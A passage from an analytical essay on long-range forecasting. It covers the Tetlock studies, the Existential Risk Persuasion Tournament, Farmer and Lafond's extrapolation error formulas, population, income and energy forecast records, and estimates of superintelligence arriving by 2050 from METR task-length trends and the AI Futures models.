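- Forecasters counted as specialists because of how they described their own careers. Nobody tested their knowledge.
- People had about a minute for each country.
- The scale allowed only multiples of 10%, and the instructions told people to round very small chances down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero.
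- The questions were fairly easy and came from a calm period of history.
- History ran only once, so nobody can know whether a given outcome was likely or lucky.

The evidence for the specialists' lead is also weaker than it looks. The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, but the periods overlap and only three countries acquired nuclear weapons.

Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolated the decline in accuracy beyond 25 years. On their fitted curves, after just over 50 years border forecasts become no better than saying 50% every time, while the nuclear specialists still do better than that after a century. The curves are fitted to only three time horizons. Saying 50% is also a very poor strategy for rare events, so beating it would not show much skill.

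The specialists' success in forecasting nuclear weapons probably doesn't show that people can forecast superintelligence as well. By 1988 several countries had built a bomb, so specialists could study what it took. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what superintelligence requires.

### How a small annual risk adds up

Anyone who gives a probability for "by 2050" has to combine the chances for all the years until then. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is:

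*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century is then 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one is 63.4%.

People tend to make one of two errors when they estimate the chance of a disaster over a long period. If the chance is 1% a year, some add up the annual chances and get 100% for a century. Others in effect average them and get 1%, because they form an impression of how dangerous the world is and hardly adjust it for the length of time. Adding is fairly accurate when the total is small. Over the 24 years to 2050, it gives 24%, close to the correct figure of 21%, while averaging still gives 1%.

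The forecasters in the study did better than either shortcut. If the risk stays constant, someone who gives an event a 20% chance within five years should give it 36% within ten and 67% within 25. On average, the forecasters' answers for later dates were about 8 percentage points away from the constant-risk figures. Those who started at 10% or more usually raised their probabilities too little, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-risk figures.

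The 1997 group also gave probabilities for the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, up to a century ahead. The table compares their average answers with what their ten-year figures would imply if the risk stayed constant.

| Within | Specialists | Implied | Generalists | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
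| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The generalists look much less consistent, but some of their gap may come from disagreement within the group. If one person thinks the annual risk is zero and another thinks it is 2%, their average is 1%. Over a century they would give 0% and 87%, which average 43%, well below the 63% that a steady 1% implies. Both people are consistent, and the formula fails only because it treats their average as a known rate.

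The same applies to one person who is unsure which rate is right, which is roughly the position of anyone forecasting superintelligence. The annual chance of its arrival would also change as AI improves. A forecaster can allow for that by giving each year its own *f*, multiplying the (1 − *f*) terms and subtracting the result from 1. This makes the arithmetic consistent but doesn't help with choosing the annual figures.

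### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats that could kill a large share of humanity or all of it. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about dates as late as 2100. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

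The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three language model tests and in a mathematics competition.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
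| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four failures are correlated, because a forecaster who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong on all four. Still, the error was large, and in the field that matters most for superintelligence, superforecasters did worse than the experts.

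Forecasters made the opposite error about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So participants were not too cautious about new technology in general.

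Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving variables or unlikely events that didn't happen.

The nuclear specialists' success against the "no change" rule can be reconciled with this, because they only matched the rule at five years and beat it at ten and 25, when more countries had tested weapons. Predicting no change is hard to beat over three years because little has had time to change. The tournament's early results may therefore be too pessimistic about how human judgement compares with that rule over longer periods. It is less clear how human judgement compares with continuing a trend, a rule that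 also does well on slow-moving variables and that Tetlock and colleagues did not test.

The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. In the older study of nuclear weapons and borders, averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead, perhaps because people's errors were more random at that range and partly cancelled out.

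The institute had hoped to use participants' accuracy on the early questions to decide whose views about the distant future to trust more. But the correlations between accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

That is a weak test, with only 38 questions and less than three years of results, but it does count against treating the experts' better record on AI as a reason to trust their higher estimates of the danger. A forecaster could easily be right about the speed of progress and wrong about what a superintelligent system would do, or whether anyone could control it.

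More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute has collected newer AGI forecasts.

The participants also had four months to persuade one another, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters moved the other side much. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that supports their views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. But people who expect AI to become dangerous only once it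 is much more capable would also make forecasts like these.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if someone eventually calculates it. A $100 prize payable in 2050 is worth about $31 today at 5% interest, so it gives them little reason to think hard. A prize wouldn't help at all with some questions, such as whether humans will go extinct, because nobody could collect it for correctly predicting extinction.

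The tournament's organisers tried to avoid waiting decades to score forecasts by rewarding people for predicting other participants' answers. A forecaster gives a probability for an event by 2100 and also guesses what a group of other forecasters will say. The organisers can score the guess as soon as the group has answered. If the others are well informed and think carefully, a good way to predict their answer is to study the evidence just as carefully. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants also had an incentive to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

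The obvious problem is that the group may be wrong. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 privately thought AI had a 30% chance of reaching gold-medal standard in mathematics by 2025, but correctly guessed that the other superforecasters would say about 2%. She would have got an excellent score, and so would a colleague who believed the 2% himself. The scores don't distinguish between them, or reveal an error that everyone shares. The method may even discourage people from looking for evidence that the rest of the group doesn't have, because such evidence won't help them predict the group's answer.

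It can measure how well people understand one another's views. The people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. That is useful to know before a debate, but it doesn't show who is right about the risk.

The choice of scoring rule also matters for rare disasters. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, only a little worse than the 0.81 for one who gave it 10%. The logarithmic score, which is −ln(*p*) when the event happens, gives them 4.6 and 2.3, so the first forecaster's penalty is twice as large. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes because it penalizes forecasters much more for dismissing a real danger.

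They also calculated how the forecasters in their study would have scored if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' good reputation depends partly on there having been no such war, because they had given lower probabilities of war than the generalists. With a war, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73.

Forecasters can also break a distant question into parts, some of which resolve sooner. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. The first thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The second thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. Any scoring rule would give their 18% forecasts the same score. But if they had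 also stated the parts, their disagreement about survival would have been visible, and each year the regime lasted would have been evidence for the second person's view. North Korea's nuclear test in 2006 then supported the first person's view that a surviving regime would probably get the bomb.

Forecasters could divide the question of when superintelligence will arrive in a similar way. For example, they could ask how much AI research will be automated by 2030, and then how likely superintelligence is by 2050 given each answer. They could check the 2030 forecasts within a few years, but not the conditional ones.

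## Which trends can be carried forward to 2050, and how large is the error?

Individual forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Most official figures for 2050 rely on the same rule. It is far more accurate for some quantities than for others, and researchers have measured how quickly some of its errors grow.

### How to extrapolate

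A forecaster starts with a series of past measurements of the same thing. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, extrapolated the costs of dozens of technologies and found such series hard to find. Electricity is a good example because a kilowatt-hour is the same product in every decade, but television sets have improved so much that their price alone understates the progress.

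The forecaster next has to decide how many past years to use (the window) and what shape the trend has. Suppose a quantity has grown from 100 to 1,000 in the last 24 years. In another 24 years, it will reach 1,900 if it adds the same amount every year, or 10,000 if it grows by the same percentage. Past data can usually distinguish these two shapes, but they are a poor guide to when growth will level off, as it must for anything with a ceiling, such as the share of homes with electricity.

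Forecasters usually assume that technology and economic output grow by a steady percentage each year. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which the improvement of computers sped up over the long run, and they suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation for 50 years or less.

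At the long-run baseline of 1.7% growth a year, US output in 2050 would be 1.50 times its 2026 level (1.017^24). At the economists' 2.5%, it would be 1.81 times.

Neither figure is much use without an estimate of its error.

### Why the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. If *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, then each year

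*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

where *μ* is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock. The typical size of the shocks, their standard deviation, is *K*. A shock in this model is permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year is also higher. The older method fits a straight line through the logarithms and assumes that costs return to the line after a shock. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

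To forecast *τ* years ahead, they take the latest value and add *τ* times the average yearly change over the last *m* years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks will arrive. The variance of *τ* independent shocks is *K*²*τ*.
- The average change over the window may differ from the true *μ*. An average of *m* yearly changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecaster multiplies that average by *τ*, which multiplies its variance by *τ*², giving *K*²*τ*²/*m*.

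Adding the two gives a variance of *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*). Over short horizons the first term dominates, and the error grows with the square root of time. Once the horizon is longer than the window, the second term is larger, and the error grows almost in proportion to time.

From 2026 to 2050, *τ* is 24. With a window of 30 years, *τ* + *τ*²/*m* is 24 + 19.2 = 43.2. Its square root is 6.6, so the standard error for 2050 is 6.6 times the yearly one. If a product's price typically strays from its trend by 5% in a year, the price in 2050 could easily be 39% above the forecast or 28% below it. Farmer and Lafond's exact formula also multiplies the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), because the forecaster has to estimate *K* as well, but here this raises the multiple only to 6.8.

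They tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and Japanese beer. For each one, they chose many past dates and used only the six most recent years of prices at each date to forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

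The likely reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel less than they would if they were independent. Farmer and Lafond matched the errors well at nearly every horizon by assuming that 63% of each shock carries over into the next year. They chose 63% to fit those errors, which makes the match less impressive, although the same number had to fit all 20 horizons. With this correction, the multiple for 2050 rises from 6.8 to about 9.3.

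Even that is probably a little low. There was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and kept only those whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. That removed nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. They report that their basic results changed little when they removed various data, but that doesn't show what would have happened if they had kept the technologies they dropped.

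### How the window changes the answer

A forecast of solar panel costs can depend heavily on the starting year of the trend. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013, an average fall of nearly 13% a year. Since 1980 the average has been about 10%. After 24 years, costs would be about 4% of their starting level at the faster rate and 9% at the slower one.

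The final year matters even more. In Farmer and Lafond's method, the average change depends only on the first and last years of the window, because the values in between cancel out. If a temporary recession makes the latest output figure 10% too low, the forecast starts from too low a level and also uses too low a growth rate. The table shows the effect on a forecast 24 years ahead, along with the basic error multiple for each window, √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

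| Past years in the window | Error multiple | Forecast if the latest year is 10% too low |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.8 | 46% too low |
| 10 | 9.0 | 30% too low |
| 30 | 6.6 | 17% too low |
| 60 | 5.8 | 14% too low |

Lengthening the record from five years to 30 nearly halves the error, but going from 30 to 60 helps much less. Even an unlimited record would leave an error multiple of 4.9, because future shocks would remain. Most measures of what AI systems can do cover only a few years, so extending them to 2050 would produce errors like those near the top of the table.

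Long windows do better in the table because it assumes that the underlying rate never changes. Farmer and Lafond found that errors did shrink as they lengthened the window to 16 yearly changes, about as much as a constant rate would imply. Fewer than a third of their technologies had enough data to test a longer window. If the rate has changed, older data bias the forecast towards the old rate, and a shorter window may be better. There is no formula for choosing the right window, because a recent slowdown can look the same whether it is due to chance or to a lasting change.

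### Population and income

Population is the easiest large quantity to forecast for 2050, because everyone who will be 25 or older that year has already been born. In 1958 the United Nations projected a population of 6.28 billion for 2000. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared this with the later estimate of 6.06 billion and found an error of only 3.6%. Of the other UN projections it checked, only the one from 1968 missed by more than 4%.

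Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) extends the comparison to 2020. Most projections were within 1% or 2%, and none was off by more than 5%. This is hard to reconcile with the council's figure of 7% for the 1968 projection. Part of the difference may come from the population estimates used to check the projections, because the UN keeps revising its estimates for past years. By 1996 it had changed its figure for 1950 seventeen times.

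World totals make the method look better than it is, because an overestimate for one country offsets an underestimate for another. For individual countries, the National Research Council found an average error of 17% after 30 years. Twenty-year projections were off by an average of 19% for countries with under a million people and 4% for those with over 100 million. In the Middle East and North Africa, 25-year projections missed by almost 25%, partly because nobody had predicted the flows of migrants.

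The error also varies by age group. Projections of the number of people aged roughly 15 to 64 were usually within 2% for large regions. But in Europe and North America, projections made 15 years ahead had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 and over. Forecasters had overestimated birth rates and underestimated how long people would live, and the second error is the more expensive one for pension planners.

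Income is much harder to project because its growth rate can drift over the decades. Farmer and Lafond's formula has no term for this drift. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) allow for it in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, which covers income per head in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They smooth out business cycles and other movements shorter than about 15 years. They then split each country's income into a trend shared by all countries and the country's own slowly changing position above or below that trend.

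For the United States, they give a two-in-three chance that growth in income per head will average between 0.6% and 2.7% a year over 50 years. Over the 24 years to 2050, those rates would raise income per head from about $70,000 to between $81,000 and $133,000. The real range for 2050 is probably at least that wide, because they find average growth less certain over 50 years than over 100, and 24 years is shorter still. The range includes both the $100,000 baseline and the economists' $120,000, so an income of $120,000 in 2050 would be weak evidence that AI had changed the trend.

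The drift accounts for much of this width. If yearly growth typically differs from its average by two percentage points, Farmer and Lafond's basic formula with a 30-year window gives an error of about 13% in 2050. Müller and colleagues' range corresponds to an error of about 25%.

Even with more than a century of data, they could not learn how quickly the trend drifts. Their estimate of the drift was almost the same as their starting assumption. When they assumed more drift, the recent slowdown in rich countries counted for more, so the central forecast fell and the range widened. The forecast therefore depends on how much weight recent years get, although using only the years since 1950 gave similar forecasts.

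Müller and colleagues also tested the model by ending the data in 1977, 1987 or 1997 and forecasting the next 20 to 40 years. The 1987 and 1997 forecasts of individual countries' positions were reasonably well calibrated. The 1977 forecasts were too optimistic, as about half of the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted ranges. The debt crises of the 1980s and the collapse of the Soviet bloc may explain some of that. The test produced only six overlapping forecasts of the trend that all countries share, which is far too few to show much.

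Other methods give similarly wide ranges. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, built ranges for US growth over 10 to 75 years that allow the average growth rate to drift. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, combined a statistical approach with a survey of experts. Their median for growth in world income per head from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They concluded that studies of climate change had assumed far too little uncertainty about growth. Nobody can check that range for decades, but the experts were at least no more certain than the statistics justified.

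### Energy, technology costs and politics

American energy forecasts have a worse record than population projections. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviewed dozens of forecasts from the 1970s of US energy use in 2000. Actual use was 105 exajoules, at the very bottom of the forecast range. Almost every forecaster had considered such a low figure implausible. One exception was Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency.

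The forecasters had assumed that energy use would continue to track economic growth closely. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, Americans found ways to produce more with less energy, and the link weakened. Energy use depends on prices, laws and habits, which can all change within a few years. Population can't change as quickly, because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born.

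Some energy forecasts also had a purpose besides accuracy. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that electricity demand would keep growing at its historical rate, in a report that Craig and colleagues describe as designed to sell nuclear power plants. Demand growth fell to a few percent a year after the oil shocks. Other forecasts may have failed because people acted on them. If a government tightens efficiency standards in response to a forecast that demand will exceed supply, the forecast turns out wrong but was still useful. Craig and colleagues consider this a success. That is reasonable for a warning, but it makes it harder to learn from the record how accurate such forecasts could have been.

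Technology costs follow clear trends, but forecasts of them have large errors. Suppose a technology's cost falls by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%, as happened with solar panels. The central forecast for 2050 is 9% of today's cost. After correcting for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, there is a two-in-three chance that the cost will be between 2% and 36% of today's. Anyone planning a power grid can rely on such a technology becoming cheaper, but not on a particular cost. For solar panels themselves, Farmer and Lafond forecast a chance of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level.

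Technologies whose costs fall slowly are more predictable. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of American milk fell by about 2% a year, with yearly shocks of about the same size. By the same calculation, its price in 2050 would probably be within about 20% of the forecast, while the cost of the solar-like technology would be within a factor of four. The pattern was consistent across the 53 technologies, but Farmer and Lafond could only guess at the cause. One guess is that investors accept more risk in return for faster progress.

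Expert opinion isn't necessarily a better guide to costs than the trend. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. An advantage of their method is that its past errors are known, but they recommend using it alongside expert judgement.

Politics is the least suitable subject for extrapolation, because elections, wars and secessions don't form a series that changes at a steady rate. The closest thing to extending a trend is to predict that nothing will change. Over 25 years, that prediction was wrong for nine of the 40 borders in Tetlock's study, and human forecasters were more accurate.

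Political events also cause many of the errors in the other forecasts. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 upset the energy projections, and changes in immigration policy upset population projections. Müller and colleagues' estimates suggest how much easier it is to forecast income in a politically stable country. Over 50 years, income relative to the shared trend typically shifts by a factor of about 1.4 in Australia and about 3.8 in Liberia, which went through two civil wars.

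### Changes of regime

The main objection to all these methods is that they can't foresee a change in whatever produces the trend. Craig and colleagues point out that long-range energy models assume relationships change gradually, although a single event can change them permanently, and that such events become more likely as the horizon lengthens. They contrast the way people use energy, which changes over time, with a satellite's orbit, which engineers can calculate far ahead with great precision because the same physical laws always govern it.

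The error range doesn't solve this problem, because it is estimated from the same past data as the trend. An analyst in 1972 who carefully measured how much energy demand had varied during decades of cheap oil would have found a narrow range, with no information about what Americans would do when oil became expensive.

Several of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied went through sudden changes of trend, and the measured forecast errors include the effects of those changes. Forecasting still worked reasonably well, so such breaks are not large or common enough to make extrapolation useless. But each break affected the cost of only one product, and the data cover only a few decades. Nothing in the sample resembles a machine that could take over most research.

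A more common reply is that people often announce breaks in trends, and most of them don't happen. Forecasters would have been more accurate if they had ignored the following three announcements. The Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to become much cheaper and take a growing share of the market, but by the 1980s American utilities had stopped ordering new plants. In 1973 President Nixon announced a plan to end oil imports by 1980, but imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973. More recently, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament expected much faster progress in carbon removal and clean hydrogen than occurred.

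Many economists reason this way about AI. Those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave, on average, a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. Moderate progress would include AI that could do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. Yet most forecast growth fairly close to the historical trend. Their reasons included past base rates, an ageing population, infrastructure bottlenecks and the decades that earlier general-purpose technologies took to affect the whole economy.

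The reply is a good reason to distrust any particular announcement of a break, but it is weaker evidence that breaks are rare. Nobody seems to have systematically counted announced breaks, and the embarrassing ones are easy to remember. A count would also miss breaks that hardly anyone announced, such as the fall in energy use per dollar of output after 1973. In the tournament where people expected too much of hydrogen, they also expected far too little of AI.

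The growth record is weaker evidence than it looks that the trend will continue to 2050. Müller and colleagues found that a constant trend of 1.9% a year is compatible with rich countries' growth from 1900 to 2017, including two world wars and the Great Depression. These countries never moved to permanently explosive growth in those 118 years. But if such a break had a constant 2.5% chance of occurring each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only yearly chances above about 2.5%, and a 2.5% yearly chance adds up to 46% by 2050.

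A yearly chance of 0.1% fits the record much better, and it adds up to about 2% by 2050. But this comparison assumes the chance in 2040 is the same as in 1940, when nobody had built a general-purpose electronic computer. A forecaster needs evidence about AI itself to choose between 2% and 46%.

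## How likely is superintelligence before 2050?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will match human experts by 2050 mostly run from about 40% to 90%. Over 24 years, a constant yearly chance of 2.1% gives a 40% chance, and 9.1% gives 90%. The record of economic growth is consistent with a yearly chance of at most 2.5% for a break in the trend, so anyone who accepts the 9.1% rate must think the chance of a break has risen sharply in recent years.

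Few forecasters publish a probability for superintelligence, so an estimate has to start from forecasts of weaker AI and allow for the time between that AI and superintelligence.

### Current estimates and their thresholds

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates when there will be AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about 2029 to 2126.

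Ord also describes the timeline of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considers 2028 the most likely single year but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

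Two larger groups expect later dates. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, gave October 2032 for the "first general AI system" in its July 2026 list of questions on AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. Under the survey's demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

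| | Threshold | Median | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (early 2026) | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | Just under 90% |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system | 2032 | Not stated |
| Ord (March 2026) | Could take over the world, and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | About 66% |
| AI researchers (2023) | Outperforms humans at every task | 2047 | Just over 50% |
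| Forecasting Research Institute experts (spring 2026) | Outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at affordable cost | About 2057 | About 40% |

Ord doesn't state a probability for 2050, so the 66% is an interpolation. It assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, with a different width on each side of the median. The year 2050 is about 24 years away, twice the wait to Ord's median. The same curve gives a 21% chance within five years, close to Ord's stated "1 in 5", so it probably fits his view reasonably well.

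The AI Futures Project has published newer dates than those Ord used. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was January 2035. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved both about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier again in August.

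The August update also clarified that these dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group had been vague about this before. The chance that AI actually arrives by a given date must therefore be somewhat lower than in its newest forecasts.

### From AGI by 2100 to superintelligence by 2050

The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance that the date falls by 2050 gives a 40% chance of AGI by then. The same calculation with their other dates gives a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the chance reaches one half in about 2057. Quoting the panel's median as 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047, so their chance of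 AGI by 2050 is slightly higher than 40%.

The 40% is only approximate because it is the product of two medians, each taken from a separate set of answers. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 20%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 80%, 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each panellist's own two answers gives 80%, 24% and 10%, with a median of 24%. If the panellists had instead given the second set of answers in the order 50%, 80% and 30%, the median would be 50%. Without the individual answers, we can't tell whether the 40% is too high or too low.

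The panel estimated the chance that more than half of its own members will *agree* that AGI exists, which is slightly different from the chance that AGI will exist. The members could agree years after AGI arrives, or before it does. Such wording is easy to misreport, and a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute had to correct its account of an earlier question for that reason.

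Another answer from the same survey suggests that the 40% would be higher under a less demanding definition. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, including 11% for an impact like the rise of humans. Yet their implied chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20%. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but the experts seem to think that AI could transform society without passing the institute's test.

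AGI by 2050 doesn't guarantee superintelligence by 2050. A system could do most office work as well as a very good professional and still be no better than the best scientists. If AGI arrived in 2048, there would be little time left to build anything better. If superintelligence always follows the panel's AGI after a fixed delay, and the chance of AGI grows evenly between 2039 and 2050, then the chance of superintelligence by 2050 is 38% with a one-year delay, 31% with a five-year delay, and 22% with a ten-year delay.

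Opinions differ widely on how soon superintelligence would follow machines that can do every task. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that surveyed AI researchers saw about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion once such machines existed. In an intelligence explosion, AI rapidly improves by designing better AI. Without one, superintelligence could still come, but more slowly.

*AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) forecasts superintelligence directly, defining it as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's estimate starts from an "automated coder", an AI that can replace an AI company's entire programming staff. He gave this a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085, with a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years. On a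 curve like the one for Ord, the chance of an automated coder by 2047 is about 75%. Multiplying this by 60% gives about a 45% chance of superintelligence by 2050. That figure is lower than his views imply, because a coder that arrived in 2032 would have 18 years to lead to superintelligence, not three, and because he has since moved his dates earlier.

### Extrapolating task lengths

Much of the case for early dates comes from measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks. METR measures how long each task takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time. That length has grown exponentially. In April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that it was doubling every four months, and Lifland estimated every four and a half months.

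In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours. Kokotajlo's median guess was that an automated coder would need to reach the same success rate on tasks that take a year. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the task length would have to double log₂(2,000/3.1), or 9.3, times. He had earlier wondered whether the tasks might need to be as long as 100 years, which would take 16 doublings. The table shows when a steady trend would reach each length.

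| Required task length | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Mid-2029 | 2035 |
| 100 years | Late 2031 | 2042 |

Every date is before 2050, even with tasks 100 times longer and progress three times slower. For 2050, the exact speed of the trend therefore matters less than whether it lasts and whether it measures the right thing.

Both are doubtful. Kokotajlo and colleagues follow a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted so far, and they wouldn't confidently extend this one for thirty years. Their simulations run past 2050, but they accept that these become less reliable the further ahead they go. METR's tests have become too easy for the newest models, so it is hard to tell whether the trend is still holding. Even if it is, an automated coder isn't a superintelligence, and the tests cover only software.

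Progress on this measure has been faster than the institute's panel expected. Its median expert forecast an 80% task length of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but the Claude preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. The panel's AGI dates may therefore be too late, but this is weak evidence because, in the institute's earlier tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their estimates of long-term risks.

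### Speeding up AI research

In August 2026 the AI Futures group gave more weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If this speed-up is *U*, the group's simple model assumes that *U* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. The time needed to reach a target *U*\* is then

*t* = *d* × log₂[(*U*\* − 1)/(*U* − 1)]

where *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

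The present speed-up is very uncertain. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average speed-up of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the doubling time stayed the same, even a speed-up of 1.04 would delay the date only to about April 2030.

A third method, which extrapolates AI companies' revenue, gave Kokotajlo almost the same date. The agreement among the three made him slightly more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have favoured inputs that confirmed their views. The methods also share one model of how computing power and research produce better AI, so an error in that model would affect all of them.

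What happens after the automated coder depends on whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement. The group's December 2025 model gives a large role to "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Suppose that AI doubles the speed of research, and that each further doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before. If the first takes time *d*, then *n* doublings take

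*d*(1 − *bⁿ*)/(1 − *b*)

If the first doubling takes six months and *b* is 0.7, ten doublings take about 1.6 years. If *b* is 1.2, they take 13 years. The group's earlier model used about 0.7. In the newer model, with Lifland's inputs, the median *b* from better research taste alone is 1.2, though doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. More computing power and better coding would speed up progress further. The model therefore allows both a jump to superintelligence within months and an intelligence explosion that stalls until companies build more computers.

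### Limits on growth and outside views

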